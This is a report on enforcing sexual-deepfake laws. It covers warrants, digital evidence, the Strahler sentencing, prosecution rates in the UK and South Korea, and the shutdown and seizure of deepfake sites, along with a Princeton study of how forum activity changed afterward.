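The FBI's investigation of Simon Tuck shows how much a known suspect helps. The FBI accuses him of harassing the husband of a woman he exercised with, including through threats and false reports to the husband's employer. In January it obtained a warrant for Tuck's conversations with Grok, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. X handed over the prompts for about 200 pornographic videos.

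Even with those records, it could be disputed who was in the videos. The FBI's affidavit describes a woman who "closely resembled" the man's wife, and the one prompt that Court Watch quotes describes a blonde tennis player without naming anyone. The FBI also had months of threats and false reports to support its request for a warrant. A woman who has only a strong suspicion about a colleague has much less evidence to offer.

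#### Getting a warrant

Suspicion alone is not probable cause. If a victim's holiday photo was on a public page, anyone could have copied it, and a colleague's dislike of her proves little. The case for searching his phone is much stronger if a friend has seen the deepfake on it and will say so. If American police search without proper grounds, a court may refuse to admit what they find.

English police face a different problem with version 1, which is getting a warrant to search the man's home. The usual power to get one applies only to offences that the Crown Court can try, and the creation offence is not one of them. Police can arrest him and take the phone he is carrying, but they may be unable to seize the laptop in his bedroom. If they reasonably suspect that he also shared the picture to humiliate her, they can seek a warrant for that more serious offence.

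A locked phone causes more delay. With a judge's permission, English police can order a suspect to unlock it. Refusing carries up to two years in prison, four times the maximum for making the deepfake. American courts disagree about whether the right against self-incrimination lets a suspect keep a passcode secret.

#### Proving that he made it

To show that a suspect made the deepfake found on his phone, and didn't just have it, police would look for the victim's original photo saved a few minutes before the fake, a nudify site in his browsing history, or a receipt for credits on such a site. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told Michigan Public that it is incredibly difficult to know which tool someone used without access to their device or browsing history. There are too many tools for police to ask every company whether the suspect was a customer.

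Even when police or a victim's family know which tool someone used, the company that runs it may not help. IBTimes UK's *Man Dies by Suicide After Using Grok AI* (2026) describes an amended lawsuit alleging that Grok generated about 7,000 sexual images of a girl for her stepfather and that xAI failed to provide key evidence.

Prosecutors also have to show that the suspect was the person using the device, since a brother or flatmate may know the passcode. Ordinary activity on the device can settle this better than technical evidence. If the suspect was texting his mother from the same phone two minutes before the picture appeared, it is hard to believe someone else had it.

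### The case of James Strahler

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and identifying him was not the hard part. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio says in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes* that he harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images between December 2024 and June 2025. Three were former partners, according to ABA Journal's *Man who generated sexually explicit deepfakes may be first convicted*.

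He made a pornographic video that appeared to show one woman with her father and sent it to her coworkers. He told the women's mothers that he would circulate explicit images of their daughters unless they sent him nude photos of themselves. He also left voicemails threatening rape, and his threats mentioned the women's home addresses.

One woman told police that she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts in nine days. Strahler admitted sending the material. Police charged him with several misdemeanours (minor crimes) on 5 January 2025 and released him. Cole reports that he kept stalking and harassing his victims. More misdemeanour charges followed in April, and he was free on a $50,000 bond when other women came forward in June. Local police then turned to the FBI. Federal prosecutors filed charges on 23 June, according to the television channel A&E.

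Police had a confession in the first weeks of the case, yet the harassment continued for about five months. Stricter release conditions might have prevented that, though more tracing powers would not have. An earlier referral to the FBI might also have prevented it, since the threats and stalking could have supported federal charges even before the TAKE IT DOWN Act existed.

His phone had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on it, and investigators used information from it to find more victims. He had also put the faces of boys from his community into sexual videos. He posted more than 700 images, some of real people and some of animated characters, to a site devoted to child sexual abuse. Software or investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on the phone for nudity, altered child abuse material or violence.

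#### What the 15 years were for

Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years on 8 September. Court Watch lists the charges in the indictment. The maximums below are the usual ones for each count.

| Charge | Counts in the indictment | Usual maximum per count |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing digital forgeries of adults | 1 | 2 years |
| Cyberstalking | 2 | 5 years |
| Producing obscene images of child sexual abuse | 1 | 20 years |

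Cole gives only the total sentence, but these maximums show roughly how much each count could have contributed. The forgery count can account for at most two of the 15 years. Even if Strahler received the maximum for that count and both cyberstalking counts, and had to serve the terms one after another, they would total 12 years, so at least three must come from the child material count. That count alone could account for all 15. Judges often let a defendant serve several terms at the same time. If the judge did so here, the forgery conviction may not have added any prison time.

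The forgery count also covered only a small part of what he did. Congress cannot punish people for acts that were not crimes when they committed them, and the Act became law on 19 May 2025, so the count could cover only what he published in roughly the last five weeks before the federal charges.

Other prison sentences in the same federal district suggest what punishment a case without child sexual material might bring. *Columbus man sentenced to more than 4 years in prison for cyberstalking* and *Maryland man sentenced to prison for cyberstalking Ohio victims*, two announcements from the same prosecutors' office, concern men who harassed people online before today's image tools existed.

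| Defendant | Main crimes | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| James Strahler | Child abuse images, cyberstalking, digital forgeries | 180 months |
| Austin Pittman | Child pornography, including AI-altered pictures | 168 months |
| Omoruyi Uwadiae | Cyberstalking, extortion and identity theft | 51 months |
| Vincent Brocoli | Cyberstalking | 30 months |

Four cases are too few to establish a typical sentence, and their facts vary widely. Brocoli, for instance, harassed a woman and her parents for more than two years. Still, there is a wide gap in sentences between the first two rows and the last two, which fits what the maximums suggest about Strahler.

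The man in version 3 has posted one fake nude of an adult and has not stalked or threatened her. He would face at most two years in prison, and a judge could give him probation instead. The low maximum may also affect whether anyone prosecutes him. Federal prosecutors have limited time, and a case with children, threats and several victims will usually seem more urgent.

#### Two cases in Brooklyn

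The cases against two men charged in New York in May 2026 may become a better guide to the Act than Strahler's. Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez allegedly posted thousands of sexual deepfakes, according to *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. The people depicted included celebrities and politicians, but also the defendants' acquaintances. CP24's *Two men charged with creating AI-generated porn under new law targeting deepfakes* (2026) reports that the men do not appear to be connected.

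The complaints announced in May rely on the Act itself. If either case reaches trial, a jury may have to decide questions that Strahler's guilty plea avoided, such as whether a defendant intended harm. But thousands of pictures and famous victims make a case more attractive to prosecutors, so the charges are weak evidence of how they would respond to a single picture of an office worker.

### How many complaints lead to charges

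Refuge calls conviction rates for sharing intimate images in the UK "woefully low". In 2023 it published figures from 24 police forces in England and Wales, which had recorded 13,860 intimate image offences between January 2019 and July 2022. About 4% of these, or roughly 550, led to a charge or summons, and there must have been fewer convictions than that.

Those figures mostly concern real photos, and at the time prosecutors had to prove that the offender intended to cause distress. Parliament removed that requirement from the basic offence in January 2024, which should have made charging easier. The change did not address anonymous accounts or foreign companies, so the rate for synthetic images posted by strangers could still be low.

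South Korean police report much better results. From November 2024 to October 2025 they recorded 4,413 online sex crimes, including 1,553 involving deepfakes, and solved 3,411 of the total, or about 77%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the English one, because Korean police count a case as solved when they catch a suspect, before any prosecutor or court has decided anything. It also covers all online sex crimes, so the rate for deepfakes alone may differ.

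Even so, differences in how the two countries count probably don't explain all of such a large gap. South Korea lets officers go undercover in these investigations, and the messaging app Telegram, which had long ignored South Korean police, began giving them user data in late 2024. Also, many suspects are teenagers who share pictures of classmates, and a school can often work out who shared them.

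The United States has no comparable figures because national crime statistics do not count sexual deepfakes of adults separately. Federal prosecutors have announced a handful of cases, but nobody knows how many women complained to local police and heard nothing more.

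## Whether shutting down sites reduces the abuse

Closing a website can take hundreds of thousands of synthetic intimate images offline in a day, even when police cannot trace the people who posted them. Since May 2025, a service provider, federal agents and a New York prosecutor have shut down several large sites that hosted such images. It is less clear whether people then shared fewer of the images or just moved to other sites.

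### The end of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes was itself the product of a shutdown, launching about a week after Reddit banned r/deepfakes in 2018. By November 2023, people had watched its videos more than 1.5 billion times, according to NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). More than 1,000 of the videos showed rape or other violent abuse.

On 5 May 2025, visitors to MrDeepFakes found only a notice. According to the notice, a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service, and the site could not continue because data had been lost. The operators added that they would not relaunch it and that any site claiming to be MrDeepFakes would be fake. They did not name the provider or explain its decision.

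The timing of the closure fits two explanations. The House had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act a week earlier, so the provider may have wanted to avoid legal trouble. Journalists were also investigating who ran the site, and published their findings two days after it closed. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) mentions their investigation, rather than the Act, as the background to the closure.

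If the notice was accurate, the site lost its files as well as its web address. That helped the people in the videos even if every user moved to another forum, because a new site starts without the old archive. Some users will have saved copies of the videos, though.

### The seizures of 2026

In June 2026 federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, two addresses for what appeared to be the same site. They were the first domains seized under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had told the Americans about the site, and the Americans shared their evidence with France, where police arrested the alleged operator in Nice on 10 June.

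The site dated from 2007 and offered more than 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, according to the Paris prosecutor's office (2026). It had 200,000 user accounts and nearly 4 million views a month. Police also seized cryptocurrency worth €48,521, which the prosecutor described as advertising income. The alleged operator was due to stand trial on 7 July on charges that carry up to seven years in prison.

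On 14 September the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced that his office had seized the domains of 12 more sites, which published and sold sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people. His office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) calls this the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites. It may be the largest by number of sites, but CFAKE alone showed more than ten times as many people.

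Cole reports that Bragg relied on a 2023 state law and said his office could act against any site accessible from Manhattan. Most public websites are. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that he would not say whether arrests or charges would follow and that his office did not release the sites' names. Withholding the names avoids publicizing the sites but makes it hard for outsiders to check whether they have returned.

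Federal prosecutors in Virginia announced two more operations in October. One closed two sites used to spread child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026). The other seized the domain of a "bulletproof" site, a term for services that ignore complaints and legal demands. The department's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) lists nonconsensual intimate images and money laundering among the kinds of crime that involved the site.

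Most of the people shown on the deepfake sites were famous. CFAKE specialised in female celebrities, including heads of state and members of royal families. The Manhattan office describes the people on its 12 sites as "primarily public-facing". On MrDeepFakes, 95.3% of the targets were celebrity women.

It makes sense for prosecutors to start with such sites because one court order can help thousands of people. If the man in version 3 of the coworker example had posted his picture on one of them, it would have gone offline with the rest. But if he posted it on a general forum, a prosecutor would be very unlikely to seize the whole forum over one picture.

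### What happens to the files, the operator and the users

Browsers translate a domain name such as cfake.com into the numerical address of a server. Verisign, an American company, runs the registry for every domain name ending in .com. The U.S. District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026) ordered Verisign to direct both CFAKE names to government servers, which display a seizure notice, and to stop anyone from changing or transferring the names.

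The government could seize the domain names before anyone was convicted, but a magistrate judge first had to find probable cause that the names would be subject to forfeiture if someone were convicted. Keeping them permanently may be harder, because the forfeiture rule cited in the warrant applies when a court sentences a person under the Act, and the alleged operator was facing trial in France.

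CFAKE stated on its landing page that its pictures were "digitally retouched" and not a true representation of the celebrities. The judge approved the warrant anyway. The approval is only modest support for the view that labeling a realistic picture as altered does not exempt it from the Act, because nobody argued the other side.

Redirecting a domain does not delete any files, so the operator can keep the server running and connect it to a new address. In the CFAKE case, American investigators had also seized a server, which they passed to Paris in early May. Yet both addresses still led to the working site on 5 June, when an agent swore the statement supporting the warrant. The operator presumably had another copy of the site.

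An operator who is still free can register a new domain name within minutes. Someone registered SOCFAKE.com on 14 May 2025, nine days after MrDeepFakes closed and five days before President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The warrant gives no reason for the registration, but a second address is useful if the authorities take the first. Operators can also choose an address ending that a foreign registry controls, so that American agents need another country's help. For these reasons, the arrest in Nice probably did more to keep CFAKE offline than redirecting the addresses did.

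When a site is shut down, its users lose a meeting place but keep whatever they have saved. CFAKE listed more than 1,000 uploaders by screen name, and neither the American nor the French announcement mentions charges against any of them. A seized server may contain records that help identify some uploaders, but police would then have to trace each one.

### Three forums after MrDeepFakes closed

The most detailed evidence on what users do next comes from Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, who wrote *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (February 2026). They tracked three sites from November 2024 to the end of September 2025:

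- Website A, a forum with 2.7 million registered users, has a deepfake section that admits only pictures of adults who meet its criteria for fame.
- Website B is an image-sharing site where users tag their own uploads with labels such as "AI-generated".
- 4chan has an Adult Requests board, where people ask strangers to find or make sexual pictures.

The researchers left the first two sites unnamed so as not to send them visitors.

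Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used synthetic control to predict how the deepfake section would have changed without the closure. They combined other pornographic sections of the same site, weighted so that together they matched the deepfake section's past. Comparing the number of posts before and after the closure would not have been enough, because a forum might have been growing anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deepfake section normally gets 500 posts a week, section X gets 800 and section Y gets 300. A mix of 40% of X and 60% of Y also comes to 500. If X later rises to 900 and Y stays at 300, the same mix gives an expected 540 posts for the deepfake section. If the deepfake section actually gets 700, the excess is 160. The real calculation looks for percentages that match many weeks, not just one.

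The table shows the average weekly difference from the prediction in the 23 weeks after the House vote of 28 April 2025. New contributors are people who had not posted for two months.

| Section | What the researchers counted | Weekly difference | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
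| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

To check whether the result could be a coincidence, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the 26 comparison sections, as if the law and the closure had been aimed at that section, and measured how much worse the predictions became after April. The predictions worsened more for Website A's deepfake section than for any of the others. If nothing unusual had happened to that section, it would rank first about one time in 27, which gives the p-value of 0.037.

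Over the 23 weeks, the section on Website A had about 17,000 more posts than predicted, a large increase given that it had 75,297 posts in the whole study. On Website B, the number of posts tagged "Fakes" stayed close to the prediction. The number tagged "Celebrities" fell below it, but seven unrelated sections had more unusual results, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

### What people asked for on 4chan

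Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 randomly chosen threads on the request board, and 86.1% asked for synthetic images of someone. Some users wanted a person undressed, and others wanted a face put on another body or a photo turned into a sexual video. The 86.1% does not include requests for leaked photos.

Users often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates, and most seemed to be private individuals. This is some of the clearest evidence that people do what the man in the coworker example does. The researchers did not look at the pictures, so they had to rely on what users wrote. A man might call a stranger his girlfriend, or an influencer his classmate.

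The sample shows how different the request board is from the seized sites, where most of the people were famous. It does not mean that 86.1% of the 3,294 extra weekly posts were requests, because those posts include replies, and a single thread can have dozens.

The table shows much firmer evidence of an increase on Website A than on 4chan, but Website A's deepfake section is for pictures of famous people. The evidence is weakest for 4chan, where most targets seem to be people like the coworker.

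### Did the law or the closure cause the increase?

In places, the study overstates its findings by saying that passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act "caused" the increases. The House vote and the closure of MrDeepFakes came a week apart, and the researchers treat them as one event because they cannot separate their effects. Users who had lost their usual site could have produced the same increases even if Congress had done nothing.

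Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* also required many sites to finish assessing the risks from illegal content by 16 March 2025. Posts in Website A's deepfake section began to exceed the predicted number in the middle of March, six weeks before the House vote. When the researchers used 16 March as the starting date, the average excess changed little, at 762.7 posts a week, but the break from the earlier pattern became much sharper. Users may have been anticipating the American law, which the Senate had already passed, or reacting to the British one. Something unrelated may also have started the rise. The closure of MrDeepFakes cannot have started it, because the site closed later.

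An incident took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, so the site had been back for only three days when the House voted. Comparing boards partly allows for the outage because it affected all of them, but people with unanswered requests may have returned faster than people who only wanted to browse. With only nine comparison boards, even the most extreme result possible would have a p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

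Website B's "AI-generated" tag is an imprecise measure of abuse. It covers anything made with AI, which presumably includes pictures of people who do not exist. Users choose the tags themselves, so some may have stopped using "Fakes" or "Celebrities" without posting any less.

Better software could explain much of the increase on all three sites. As image tools became easier to use, people would have posted and requested more deepfakes, while sections for ordinary photographs would have changed little. The synthetic control would count that growth as an effect of the law and the closure, because the comparison sections were mostly not about AI.

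The size of MrDeepFakes also suggests that the excess posts on other sites came from growth as well as from its former users moving there. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepFakes and only 1,880 people who had posted media. Over the site's seven years, that is about 130 posts a week, compared with an excess of 737 a week on Website A alone. The comparison is rough because MrDeepFakes was probably busier near the end and a video takes more work than a picture.

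### What the study can show about deterrence

None of the three sites in the study showed a clear, lasting fall in the deepfake activity that the researchers measured. This is good evidence against the hope that news of a federal criminal law and the loss of the best-known site would quickly scare people away from other forums.

The study cannot rule out that the law deterred some people. Suppose 1,000 people a week had been posting on a site that closed, and 600 stopped posting while 400 moved to other forums. Researchers watching only those forums would see 400 more people posting, although the total had fallen by 600. The study also did not cover private chats or images that people keep to themselves, so it provides no evidence about versions 1 and 2 of the coworker example.

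The study also ended too early to test enforcement. The criminal provisions took effect on 19 May 2025 and applied for most of the 23 weeks, but nobody was convicted under them until April 2026. People who ignore a new law may react differently once they hear of arrests. Platforms did not have to remove images on request until May 2026, almost eight months after the data end. The researchers found no sign that the three sites were removing images during the study, as one would expect before the duty began.

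### The sex advertising laws of 2018

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare their results with what happened after Congress passed FOSTA and SESTA in 2018. These laws made it easier to hold websites liable for advertisements connected with prostitution and sex trafficking. Two large advertising sites stopped operating within about two weeks. Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022) found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, sex advertisements and visits to sites outside American jurisdiction had increased significantly.

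The sequence is similar, but people who sell sex may depend on advertising for their income, which gives them a strong reason to find another site. Many people on 4chan make deepfakes for strangers for free. Some of them might stop if it became inconvenient, but cutting off payments would not stop them. Zeng and colleagues could also look at arrests and violence, but nobody has a similar measure of how many people are targeted by deepfakes each month, so researchers have to count posts.

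The Princeton study cites mixed evidence on bans. In some research, bans reduced activity and abusive language on the original platform, while in other research, users moved elsewhere and stayed active. Website A shows how a site can prepare for a shutdown. Its records point to Belize, and it has several copies at different addresses, registered through different companies. Seizing one address would probably interrupt it only briefly.

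### Measurements since then

Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* later measured traffic to the tools rather than the forums. Ten leading nudify sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Interest in making these images therefore did not collapse after the federal law passed, though visits do not measure how many images people made or shared.

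By early December 2026, no comparable study of the removal duty or the 2026 seizures appeared to exist. The June seizures would make a better test than the closure of MrDeepFakes, because Congress passed no major new law the same week. However, the removal duty had started less than a month before, so researchers would still have to separate its effects from those of the seizures. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro have released their data and code, and other researchers can ask them for the names of Websites A and B, so a follow-up could use the same forums.
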